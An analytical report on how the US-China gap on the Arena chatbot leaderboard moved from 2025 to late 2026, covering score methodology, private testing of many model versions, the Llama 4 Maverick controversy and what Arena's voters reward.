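Stanford HAI's 2025 and 2026 editions give different gaps for February 2025, 23 points and 5 points, because Google's best model ranked above OpenAI's in the first edition but not in the second. The 2025 edition lists Google first with 1,385 points, OpenAI second with 1,366 and DeepSeek third with 1,362. In the 2026 edition, the American leader is OpenAI's o1 with 1,405, and DeepSeek-R1 has 1,400. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek is almost the same in both editions, at 4 and 5 points.

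DeepSeek's score rose by 38 points between the editions. Something must have affected the models unequally, because a shift of the whole scale can't explain the smaller gap or why Google's model moved below o1.

Style control, a correction for answer length and formatting, is the most likely cause. The 2026 edition uses scores with this correction, and the 2025 edition doesn't mention it. If Google's model got more of its votes from long or heavily formatted answers than o1 did, the correction would have reversed their order. This is an inference, and there are at least two other possible causes. The 2025 edition's figures date from mid-February, while the 2026 edition gives only "February", and the leader can change within a month. Arena also changed its filters and weights several times between the two editions. In January 2026, for example, it began to apply its vote filters more consistently,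 which by its own account changed the rankings only minimally. Stanford HAI doesn't say whether its export recalculated old leaderboards under the new rules.

Outsiders could test the first explanation, because Arena has released the history of its published leaderboards, with and without style control for text. Comparing the two versions for the same day in February 2025 would show how much of the 18-point difference between the editions comes from style control. Neither edition of the AI Index includes this comparison.

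The AI Index 2026 can't be using the May 2023 scores that visitors to the site saw at the time, because style control came later. GPT-4 rose from 1,225 points in the table of 25 May 2023 to 1,322 in the 2026 edition, but most of that rise is a shift of the whole scale. GPT-4 was 171 points above Vicuna-13B in the original table and is 174 points above it in the 2026 edition's figures for May 2023, so both models rose by about 95 points.

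The same shift would have put ChatGLM-6B at about 1,016 points, but the AI Index chart shows it below 1,000. Either style control or extra votes could have lowered its score. Extra votes are a possible explanation because the model's deficit to Vicuna-13B had already grown from 133 points in late May 2023 to 160 in November, long before style control existed. Subtracting 160 from Vicuna-13B's score in the 2026 edition gives 988, which fits the chart even if style control had no effect. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

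Arena's own figure is the hardest to explain. On 14 May 2026, Arena (2026) responded to the AI Index by posting on X, "Gap three years ago: +278." Three years earlier was May 2023, but 278 matches neither that month's tables nor the AI Index. Arena didn't name the two models, the exact date or the version of the leaderboard, and it described its data as "two years of real-world use". The figure could reflect a later starting date. In November 2023, ChatGLM2-6B scored 47 points higher than ChatGLM-6B, so its arrival would have reduced August's 306-point gap to about 260. The figure might also come from scores without style control. The information Arena published with it doesn't show which explanation is right.

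The early American lead was large by either figure. GPT-4 would be expected to win 83% of its battles with the Chinese model if the gap was 278 points, and 89% if it was 356. The original tables also shifted by 52 points in two weeks of May 2023, when GPT-4 was new to the site and had met Claude in only 66 battles that did not end in a tie. The disagreement over February 2025 is smaller in points but matters more, because the best Chinese model was either 23 points behind or practically level.

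## How has the gap moved since February 2025, and has a Chinese model ever led?

Since February 2025, the country gap on the Text leaderboard has been as small as 5 points and as large as 53. On 30 November 2026 it was 39, the same as in the AI Index. A Chinese model has shared first place at least once, but none is known to have held it alone.

### Did DeepSeek-R1 take the lead?

The Stanford AI Index 2026 gives several accounts of early 2025 in the same chapter, and they don't fully agree. In the passage on the two countries, DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 by 5 points in February. According to the chapter highlights, R1 "briefly matched" the top American model, and models from the two countries have since "traded places" at the top of performance rankings several times. According to the passage on companies, DeepSeek had "briefly matched and surpassed the top U.S. systems on Arena".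 But Arena wrote in a post on 14 May 2026 that "The US has never lost #1".

Reports from the time support a tie. A post about R1 on the technology blog AI Code to Success gives the Arena result of 24 January 2025 (misprinted as 2024). R1 was third overall with 1,357 points, but it tied with o1 for first place on the leaderboard with style control. The Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post also reported R1 in third place that month. R1 was still third when the paper published *Alibaba's updated Qwen AI model overtakes DeepSeek's V3 in chatbot ranking*, with Qwen2.5-Max seventh and DeepSeek-V3 ninth.

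Several models could share a place at that time because Arena ranked models by their confidence intervals. A model's place was one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. Arena now gives each model a separate rank, in order of score, and uses the old formula only for the best place in a model's "rank spread".

A copy of the leaderboard from 25 June 2025, in Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard* (2025), shows how this worked:

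| Developer | Score | Interval | Place shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,477 | 1,472 to 1,482 | 1 |
| Google | 1,446 | 1,440 to 1,450 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 1,428 | 1,425 to 1,433 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 1,428 | 1,424 to 1,433 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 1,418 to 1,429 | 3 |
| xAI | 1,422 | 1,417 to 1,426 | 3 |

DeepSeek's model ranked third because only the two Google models had confidence intervals that started above 1,429, where DeepSeek's ended. Four models had higher scores, and the leader was 53 points ahead. A new model ties with others more easily than an old one because it has few votes and therefore a wide interval. R1 had been public for four days when it tied for first.

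It is therefore fair to say that R1 "briefly matched" the top American model, but "surpassed" is harder to defend. AI Code to Success gives o1 a score of 1,352, 5 points below R1's 1,357, but it isn't clear whether both scores come from the same version of the leaderboard. If they do, R1 had passed OpenAI's best-known reasoning model but was still only third on that list. With scores this close, R1 may also have had the highest score under style control on some day that winter. Stanford HAI doesn't name such a day, and the one pair of scores it prints puts o1 ahead.

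The claim that the two countries traded places several times has the least support. It would require a Chinese model to take first place from an American one, lose it and then take it again. Stanford HAI gives no dates or model names. It may have meant other rankings, since it refers to "performance rankings" in general, but the other figures in the same paragraph come from Arena. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, which tracks a prediction that a Chinese laboratory will top a major leaderboard, also found that Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena but none had taken and held first place.

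Arena is the better authority on this point because it has the full history of its own leaderboard. Its statement doesn't rule out R1's tie, because the United States could share first place and still have an unbroken presence at the top.

### The gap from February 2025 to November 2026

The table below gives the country gap on each date for which both models are known. The "best place" column shows the highest place the top Chinese model could have had under Arena's interval rule, given the margins of error.

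| Date | Top American model | Top Chinese model | Gap | Best place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | o1, 1,405 | DeepSeek-R1, 1,400 | 5 | – | Stanford HAI |
| 25 June 2025 | Google model, 1,477 ±5 | DeepSeek model, 1,424 +5/−6 | 53 | 3 | Cherry AI |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, 1,503 | Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1,464 | 39 | – | Stanford HAI |
| 14 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | Ernie 5.1 | 29 | – | Arena |
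| 13 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,505 ±8 | Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, 1,475 ±10 | 30 | 6 | IT之家 |
| 20 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 ±7 | Kimi K3, 1,486 ±11 | 21 | 4 | IT之家 |
| 3 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 ±6 | Qwen3.8-Max, 1,496 ±10 | 13 | 1 | IT之家 |
| 7 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 ±5 | Kimi K3 Max, 1,489 ±5 | 18 | 5 | IT之家 |
| 16 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 ±10 | Kimi K3, 1,487 ±4 | 39 | 11 or lower | IT之家 |
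| 30 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 ±10 | Kimi K3, 1,488 ±4 | 39 | 11 or lower | IT之家 |

The 2025 edition of the AI Index lists the February 2025 gap as 23 points instead of 5. Dates from July 2026 on are the dates of IT之家's weekly digests, each covering the previous week.

In the 2026 rows, the leader's expected result against the top Chinese model ranges from 52% to 56%. The American advantage has therefore varied only from very slight to modest since March 2026.

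### The gap widens again in 2025

After R1, the next large move came from Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. The model went to the top of the leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI. A Google model still held first place in June, when the gap was 53 points. With that lead, it would be expected to win 57.6% of its battles with the best Chinese model.

The June scores are not quite comparable with the others. They probably don't include style control, since Cherry AI lists the style-controlled ranking in a separate column. In that column, the DeepSeek model drops from third place to sixth. In January, style control had raised R1 from third place to joint first.

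The 53-point gap was 3.7% of the Chinese score. That fits Stanford HAI's description of the gap as fluctuating "between near parity and low single digits" over the year to March 2026.

For the second half of 2025, the AI Index chart has labels but no scores. The Chinese line is labelled with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which Arena added to its Text leaderboard on 1 August 2025, and the American line with Gemini 3 Pro, added on 18 November. MUFG's *The Evolution of Global AI LM Rankings* (2026) lists the top five models for July 2025 from Arena's data. All five are American, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first.

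### What went into the March 2026 figure

Both models in the AI Index's headline comparison were new. Arena added Claude Opus 4.6 to the Text leaderboard on 6 February 2026, its Thinking version on 9 February and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview on 15 February. Zhipu's GLM-5, which scored 1,454 points in the March data, joined on 11 February. Without Dola-Seed, the gap in March would have been at most 49 points.

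Stanford HAI attributes the score of 1,503 to the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.6 in its country chart, but to the Thinking version in its chart of closed and open-weight models. The inconsistency hardly matters, since the two versions were only 6 points apart in July.

The top score of about 1,510 in the chapter's chart of fifteen models probably comes from an earlier date. The chart includes an xAI model that Arena added on 25 February but not OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Arena added on 5 March, so the data may be from the days in between. Stanford HAI also used different sources, taking the fifteen scores from the live leaderboard page and the country gap from an export of the historical data. All fifteen scores fall within about 46 points, and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview is tenth, so the country gap in the chart was at most about 46 points.

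Scores differ between snapshots even when the models haven't changed, because new votes arrive and Arena refits all the scores together. Adding a new model can therefore change the scores of models already listed. These shifts are usually largest in a model's first weeks. The Thinking version of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 1,503 and 1,505 from July to November 2026, by which time it had more than 58,000 votes.

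Even smaller score changes can alter the rankings. In IT之家's table of 20 July, Claude Opus 4.7 was fifth with 1,494 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was sixth with 1,493. Three days later, according to MUFG, Muse Spark 1.1 was fifth.

### Ernie 5.1 in May

In the spring, Baidu's Ernie 5.1 overtook Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview as the top Chinese model. Arena had added a preview version of Ernie 5.1 on 29 April. On 14 May, Arena put the gap at 29 points but gave no scores. If Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking scored about 1,504 then, as it did in July, Ernie 5.1 scored about 1,475.

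By 13 July, Ernie 5.1 had only 1,468 points, based on 36,321 votes, and ranked 30th on the leaderboard, IT之家 reported. Some of the decline may have occurred because its first score was too high. Two days before its May post, Arena had also begun counting votes from converted one-model chats, and over the following month it added older votes of the same kind. These chats had harder prompts, which may have suited Ernie 5.1 less well. The published scores don't separate the two effects.

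Ernie's decline had little effect on the US-China gap because Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max-Preview took its place with 1,475 points. Arena added the Qwen model to the leaderboard the same day it posted about Ernie.

### Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max in the summer

Two Chinese releases then narrowed the gap from 30 points to 13 in three weeks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and it immediately took first place on Arena's front-end coding list, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The release prompted the Axios headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On the Text leaderboard, however, Kimi K3 entered in ninth place, 21 points behind Claude Fable 5.

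Its score of 1,486 matched that of Gemini 3 Pro, which Arena had added eight months earlier. Another way to express the gap is therefore the time a Chinese model took to match an American model's score.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max came closer. Arena added it on 2 August, and in IT之家's table the next day it was fifth with 1,496 points, one point below the ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. Qwen3.8-Max's interval ran from 1,486 to 1,506, and Claude Fable 5's ran from 1,503 to 1,515. No model's interval was entirely above Qwen3.8-Max's, so Arena would have listed it as joint first under the ranking rule of early 2025.

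Two models can differ in quality even when their intervals overlap. The margin on the difference between these two scores is about ±12 points, by the same approximate calculation as for the November gap, so the American lead was between about 1 and 25 points. That is weak evidence that Claude Fable 5 was ahead, and showing the two models as joint first would have hidden it.

Qwen3.8-Max didn't keep its score. Five weeks later, IT之家 listed it in 22nd place:

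| Date | Qwen3.8-Max | Votes | Kimi K3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | – | – | 1,486 ±11 | 3,024 |
| 3 August | 1,496 ±10 | 3,327 | 1,485 ±10 | 3,556 |
| 7 September | 1,480 ±6 | 13,346 | 1,489 ±5 | 18,090 |
| 16 November | 1,484 ±5 | 36,936 | 1,487 ±4 | 41,402 |
| 30 November | 1,484 ±4 | 41,147 | 1,488 ±4 | 45,111 |

The table treats Kimi K3 and Kimi K3 Max as one model. In late July, Arena added "Max" to the name on another leaderboard to show the level of reasoning. Judging by the scores and vote counts here, it appears to have done the same on the Text leaderboard.

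Qwen3.8-Max's September score includes the early votes, so the later votes must have been less favourable to it than the 16-point drop suggests. If the score were a simple average over votes, the roughly 10,000 votes cast after 3 August alone would give a score of about 1,475. That is 21 points below the model's first score, a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

Part of the explanation is probably that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. The voters or their questions may also have changed after the first days. Arena has warned about early scores since September 2025. If it tests a model anonymously before release, it marks the score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in after release.

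Scores don't always fall like this. Kimi K3 stayed within 4 points of its first score as its votes grew from about 3,000 to 45,000. But the 13-point gap of 3 August was probably too small. With Kimi K3 as the Chinese entry, the gap that day would have been 24 points, and the gaps from July to September would have been 30, 21, 24 and 18 points. The gap would still have narrowed over the summer, but without the near-tie in August.

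MUFG's lists of Arena's top five for July of each year from 2023 to 2026 contain no Chinese model. The last list dates from 23 July 2026. Qwen3.8-Max entered the top five ten days later but was out of the top ten by early September. A yearly snapshot could easily miss such a model, and one taken while the model ranked high could make its position look more secure than it was.

### Gemini 4 widens the gap again

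Between 7 September and 16 November, the gap grew from 18 points to 39. The top American score rose by 19 points and the top Chinese score fell by 2, so nearly all of the change came from the American side, specifically Google. Arena added Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Gemini 4 Carbon entered in first place in the week of 9 to 15 November, and IT之家 listed the two models at 1,526 and 1,522 points. The best model from any other company, Meta's Muse Wonder, had 1,511. If it had been the top American model, the gap would have been 24 points.

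The gap is the same as in March, but both scores are 24 points higher. The top American score rose from 1,503 to 1,527, and the top Chinese score from 1,464 to 1,488. A shift in the whole scale is unlikely to explain the increase, because Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points in both March and November. The two countries' best models improved at different times. From March to early September, the top Chinese score rose by 25 points and the top American score by 4. After that, almost all of the gain was American.

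The Chinese models' lag, measured in time, did not shrink over the autumn. On 30 November, almost ten months after Arena added Claude Opus 4.6, no Chinese model had reached its score. Kimi K3 was 15 points below it, and both models had so many votes that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The American side of the November gap is less certain. Gemini 4 Carbon had 4,273 votes on 16 November, 4,262 a week later and 4,255 in IT之家's table of 30 November, while Gemini 4 Argon gained about 8,000 votes over the same two weeks. Arena had evidently stopped putting Carbon in battles, and its vote filters probably caused the small losses. Carbon's score is therefore based on about as many votes as Qwen3.8-Max had when it entered with 1,496 points. Qwen3.8-Max's score fell as it received more votes, and Carbon's hasn't had that test. Argon's score had moved by only 2 points as its votes increased,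 and it was 32 points ahead of Kimi K3 on 30 November.

The same problem can affect Chinese models' scores. Qwen3.7-Max-Preview, the top Chinese model on 13 July, had 3,719 votes then and 3,695 three weeks later, so its 1,475 points also came from an early batch of votes that did not grow.

Newer Chinese models had not narrowed the gap by the end of November. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1,483 ±8, slightly below the older Kimi K3, though their intervals overlap. Alibaba's newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, was on Arena's front-end coding and agent lists, but IT之家 did not list it among the Chinese models in the Text leaderboard's top thirty. If Arena had not yet ranked it there, the 39-point gap compares Google's latest models with a Chinese model from July.

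## Can developers influence where their models rank?

Developers can raise a model's Arena score without making the model better in general. They can test several versions on the site under codenames and release only the one voters prefer, and they can train on the prompts voters write. The most detailed study of both practices is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and twelve colleagues from the AI company Cohere and six universities and research institutes. Cohere's models compete on Arena, and the researchers began the study after noticing that a Cohere model appeared in fewer battles than closed models.

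Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the records came from data that Arena had published or shared with Cohere, and these data leave out unreleased models. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and assigned each codenamed model to a company based on its responses about its identity. They acknowledge this method can go wrong, and they couldn't identify 14 of the models.

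### Testing many versions and releasing one

When a company tests an unreleased model, Arena shows it to voters under a codename and sends the company the score privately. The score becomes public only if the company releases that version. In ordinary text battles during the first three months of 2025, Singh and colleagues found 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic laboratories.

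Publishing the best of several results makes a score too high on average, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits ten versions, each with a true score of 1,450, and each measured score has a random error of 5 points (one standard deviation), about what 4,800 votes would give. The ten results would typically be close to 1,442, 1,445, 1,447, 1,448, 1,449, 1,451, 1,452, 1,453, 1,455 and 1,458. The company releases the version that scored 1,458, which is 8 points too high, although every vote was honest. Testing more versions increases the error, but more and more slowly:

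| Equally good versions tested | Average error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
| 5 | 6 points |
| 10 | 8 points |
| 20 | 9 points |
| 50 | 11 points |

The error shrinks as new votes come in, because the released version is no more likely than any other to be lucky in those votes. After another 43,000 votes, the 8 points would have fallen to less than 1. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* relies on this argument and puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points for the same case, but it is an approximation that overestimates the effect, and an exact calculation gives about 14. The two sides' estimates therefore don't differ much when the versions tested are equally good.

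The researchers and LMArena disagree about the effect of testing versions that really differ. In one of the paper's simulations, testing 20 such versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a conflicting figure of 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objected that the researchers chose the spread between versions arbitrarily and that the result depends on it.

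The objection is fair, but real versions do differ, and the more important issue is what the extra points mean. If 50 versions had true scores with a standard deviation of 20 points and each got 3,000 votes, the highest measured score would be about 47 points above the average version's. About 43 of those points would reflect voters' real preference for the chosen version, and only 4 would be luck. LMArena considers the 43 points legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company with weaker models on average can then outrank a rival that submits only one.

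In March 2025, they also tested this on the site by submitting two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a small Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since the two confidence intervals, each about ±20 points, overlapped. That is correct, but the criticism still holds, because a company that can choose which score to publish will choose the higher one, even if the difference is luck. Two different versions of a larger model, both finalists in Cohere's own tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

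### Access to voters' prompts

A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer often has to rely on published data or ask Arena for a sample of up to 20% of the model's battles. Testing more versions also brings in more prompts. Cohere's share rose from 5.9% with one version on the site to 19.4% with three.

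Singh and colleagues estimate that closed models received 61.4% of the data, open-weight models 29.7%, and fully open-source models, those with the most permissive licences, 8.9%. LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models left out Llama and Gemma, and said the correct share was 40.9%. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about what "open" means. LMArena also says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users prefer that.

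A developer whose models appear in more battles receives more prompts, which is an advantage because prompts tend to recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The extra battles don't raise a model's score by themselves, since Arena weights battles to correct for them.

To measure the effect of such data, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

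| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard rose 112% in relative terms, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The training made the model better at answering Arena-style prompts but did not increase its knowledge.

LMArena replied that ArenaHard differs from Arena because it uses fixed questions and an AI judge instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But that correlation holds across ordinary models and doesn't show that a gain from targeted training would carry over to human votes. It is also hard to tell how large the gain would be for the leading companies. They may have five to ten times as much Arena data as the experiment used, which is why the researchers consider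 their estimate conservative. However, those companies also have plenty of conversations from their own users, so adding Arena's would probably help them less than it helped a small model that had been trained on none.

Arena also retires models, and it retired open ones more often. Between 3 March and 23 April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models appeared in ten battles or fewer on average, although Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired. Those 205 included almost 90% of the open models and 80% of the closed ones.

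A retired model's score reflects the prompts users sent before its retirement, and the mix of prompts changes over time. The share of Chinese prompts rose from 5–7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, then fell to 6.2% by January 2025, so the score of a model that is strong in Chinese could be higher or lower depending on when it was retired. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Like other changes in the prompts, this mainly affects comparisons across years.

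### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model tuned for Arena's voters is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in early April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1,417, second only to Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). But the score belonged to an "experimental" version that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the model people could download.

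heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised versions, and that Meta had included "Experimental" in the name. Meta had not made clear, however, that the score did not apply to the downloadable model. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions, heise online also reported.

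LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the software blogger Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site, where it was in 32nd place by 12 April.

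A fall from 2nd to 32nd is far too large to be luck, so voters did like the experimental version more than the downloadable one. The downloadable version did fairly well by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which draws on many benchmarks, ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release. The case didn't affect the country gap, because Google's model was ahead of even the experimental version.

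### Arena's rules and income

*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes private testing of many versions as an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on 1 March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, although some of Cohere's were part of the study.

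Each side is partly right. The rules that LMSYS (2024) published allowed developers to test an unreleased model under a codename, receive the result privately and withdraw the model, but the relevant passage didn't mention testing several versions at once. A later text, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, adds a sentence that allows all developers to do this. A company that had read only the original rules could easily have missed the option.

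Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Arena had adopted one of them fully by October 2026, going by its published Arena policy:

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested versions | Not adopted; the developer gets the results privately |
| Limit the number of versions, for example to three at a time | No fixed number; "subject to our system's constraints" |
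| Retire equal shares of closed and open models | No such rule |
| Choose pairings that reduce uncertainty the most | Mostly equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The "preliminary" label it later introduced applies regardless of how many versions the company tested, but Arena sets no fixed number of votes for removing it. Readers can therefore see that a score may be too high, but not how many versions the company tried.

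A repeat of the Maverick case would now break a written rule. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers models that appear on the leaderboard shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

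Private testing is still a large part of Arena's activity. The site guarantees only that 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. It also shares conversations from these tests with the developers to help them improve their models.

Arena's paying customers include some of the companies it ranks. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a research note for investors, says that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests and warns that even the appearance of bias could damage trust in the rankings. It doesn't say that this has happened. Outsiders can't use Arena's published software and votes to check private tests, because Arena removes battles from those tests from the data it publishes.

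People other than developers could also try to influence the scores. Singh and colleagues cite several studies which found that hostile users could manipulate rankings based on public votes, in some cases at low cost. They didn't investigate whether anyone had done this on Arena, and lacked the raw data to do so. Besides filtering for repeated prompts and arbitrary votes, Arena reportedly detects malicious users, protects against bots and limits votes from one internet address.

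### Do these practices favour American or Chinese companies?

In early 2025, American companies tested many more unreleased versions of their models and received much more data than Chinese companies did. The figures below come from *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Appearances count how often a company's models took part in a battle, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Developer | Country | Unreleased versions found, January–March 2025 | One model's highest share of a day's battles | Appearances |
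|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | United States | 43 | 17.9% | 671,000 |
| Google | United States | 10 | 34.2% | 1,170,000 |
| Amazon | United States | 7 | 16.4% | – |
| OpenAI | United States | 3 | 34.0% | 1,240,000 |
| xAI | United States | 1 | 22.0% | 151,000 |
| Anthropic | United States | 0 | 16.2% | 741,000 |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 15.3% | 325,000 |
| StepFun | China | 1 | 5.7% | – |
| DeepSeek | China | 0 | 13.2% | 132,000 |
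| Tencent | China | 0 | 10.4% | – |
| Zhipu | China | 0 | 7.4% | – |

The six American companies had 64 unreleased versions, and the five Chinese companies had 2. Even if all 14 unidentified models were Chinese, the American total would be four times the Chinese total. But the count covers only the three months before Llama 4 came out, and 43 of the American versions were Meta's, including 16 that appeared only on the leaderboard for questions about images. Meta didn't have the top American model on any date for which the country gap is known, and without its versions the count is 21 to 2.

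American companies' models appeared almost nine times as often as Chinese companies' models, partly because the American companies had more models on the site. The highest daily shares differ less by country, since Alibaba's was close to Anthropic's. These shares are rough estimates. OpenAI's 34% comes from a sample of 100 battles on one day, so the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points.

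The unequal treatment of open models probably put Chinese companies at a further disadvantage at that time. The best Chinese model in February 2025, DeepSeek-R1, was open-weight, while the best American models were closed. But some American models, such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, were open-weight too. The unequal treatment also no longer applied directly to the headline comparison of March 2026, because both models in it were closed.

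Luck in private testing could matter for a 5-point gap between the countries, like that of February 2025, but it can't explain most of the 53-point gap of June 2025. Google tested ten unreleased models around the time it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, and at least one of them belonged to a different product line. Even if all ten had been equally good versions of the same model, the error in its score due to luck would have been about 8 points at first and less by June.

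By the same calculation, Gemini 4 Carbon's score is about 8 points too high if the model was the best of ten equally good versions. The error will not shrink, because the model stopped collecting votes early. The number of versions Google tested is not public. Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3 both had enough votes by late November to reduce such an error to less than 2 points, so luck in choosing a version explains little of the 32-point gap between them.

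Tuning a model to voters' tastes is harder to rule out, because its effect doesn't fade as votes accumulate. It would widen the gap between American and Chinese scores only if American companies gained more from it than Chinese ones did. American companies had more data for this tuning until early 2025, but that doesn't prove that they used it, or that it helped them more than published Arena data helped Chinese companies.

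Chinese companies have also used the site heavily since then. Arena added four dated versions of Baidu's Ernie 5.0 to the Text leaderboard between 7 November 2025 and 14 January 2026, and previews of three successive Qwen Max models from Alibaba between 19 March and 14 May 2026. Amazon had five experimental versions of its Nova model on the leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026. Anyone can count these versions because their scores were public, but each one gave its developer feedback from voters and gave its country another chance at a high score.

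One newer rule could work against Chinese companies. By October 2026, Arena required models to be available to the "global public", which its April policy had not stated explicitly. A model that people can use only within China would not qualify unless its developer released the weights. Excluding a strong model this way would make the gap between American and Chinese models look larger, but Arena doesn't publish a list of models it has turned away, so readers can't tell whether this has happened.

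The evidence shows that American companies had better access to Arena than Chinese companies in early 2025, but not how many points this added to their scores or whether the advantage still exists. Arena could settle much of this by publishing how many unreleased versions each company has tested and how much conversation data each has received.

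## What do voters reward, and what do they miss?

An Arena vote records which of two answers one person preferred, usually after a single exchange, but not why. Tuning a model to win votes also makes it better if voters prefer correct and useful answers, but mostly just raises its score if they prefer long answers or a confident tone.

### Who votes, and on what?

Arena's voters are self-selected, and a small group casts many of the votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts 491,867 voter identifiers in about 1.8 million battles from May 2023 to August 2024, an average of fewer than four battles per identifier. In the 1.26 million battles it analyses most closely, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person may have several, and everyone in an office may share one. The public log of these battles doesn't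 include voters' countries or occupations.

Voters' occupations probably affect Arena scores. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, analysed more than 100,000 battles on Showdown, a rival site from the data company Scale. They found that a user's profession shapes both what they ask and which models they prefer. People in science and engineering mainly wanted help solving problems, while lawyers used the models heavily for drafting. A site with more lawyers could therefore rank the models differently.

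Arena's prompts have become more varied. In early 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. By mid-2025 the share was only slightly more than half, and the rest came in over 100 languages, according to LMArena's analysis of 140,000 conversations. It also sorted recent prompts into overlapping categories:

| Category | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Hard | 37% |
| Programming | 26% |
| Following detailed instructions | 21% |
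| More than one turn | 18% |
| Long prompt | 13% |
| Creative writing | 12% |
| Mathematics | 7% |

The standard for a "hard" prompt is modest. LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024) defines a hard prompt as one that meets several criteria, such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. A research calculation would qualify, but so might a detailed question about tax deductions. The category still distinguished between models in 2024. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, was about level with the first version of GPT-4 on English prompts but dropped in the ranking on hard ones.

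About 70% of the votes in LMArena's sample were the first in a session, so the scores mostly reflect how well a model handles the start of a conversation. A user who continues after voting gets two new models, and the site gives both the winning answer as context. When LMArena included these later rounds, Google's Gemini models and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored lower, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher.

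### Does the country gap depend on language or difficulty?

Chinese prompts made up only 6.2% of the total in January 2025, down from 16.4% in March 2024. When score gaps are small, the overall gap is roughly the average of the gaps on each kind of prompt, weighted by how common each kind is. A Chinese model that gained 100 points on Chinese prompts and nothing elsewhere would have gained about 16 points overall in March 2024, but only about 6 in January 2025.

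Arena ranks models separately by language, but the top scores can be based on very few votes. On its French leaderboard of 21 December 2025, without style control, a Baidu model was first with 1,503 ±47 points and a Google model was second with 1,502 ±31. The Baidu model had only 179 votes, and its rank spread was 1st to 38th. The top American model trailed the top Chinese model by 1 point, with a margin of error of about ±56.

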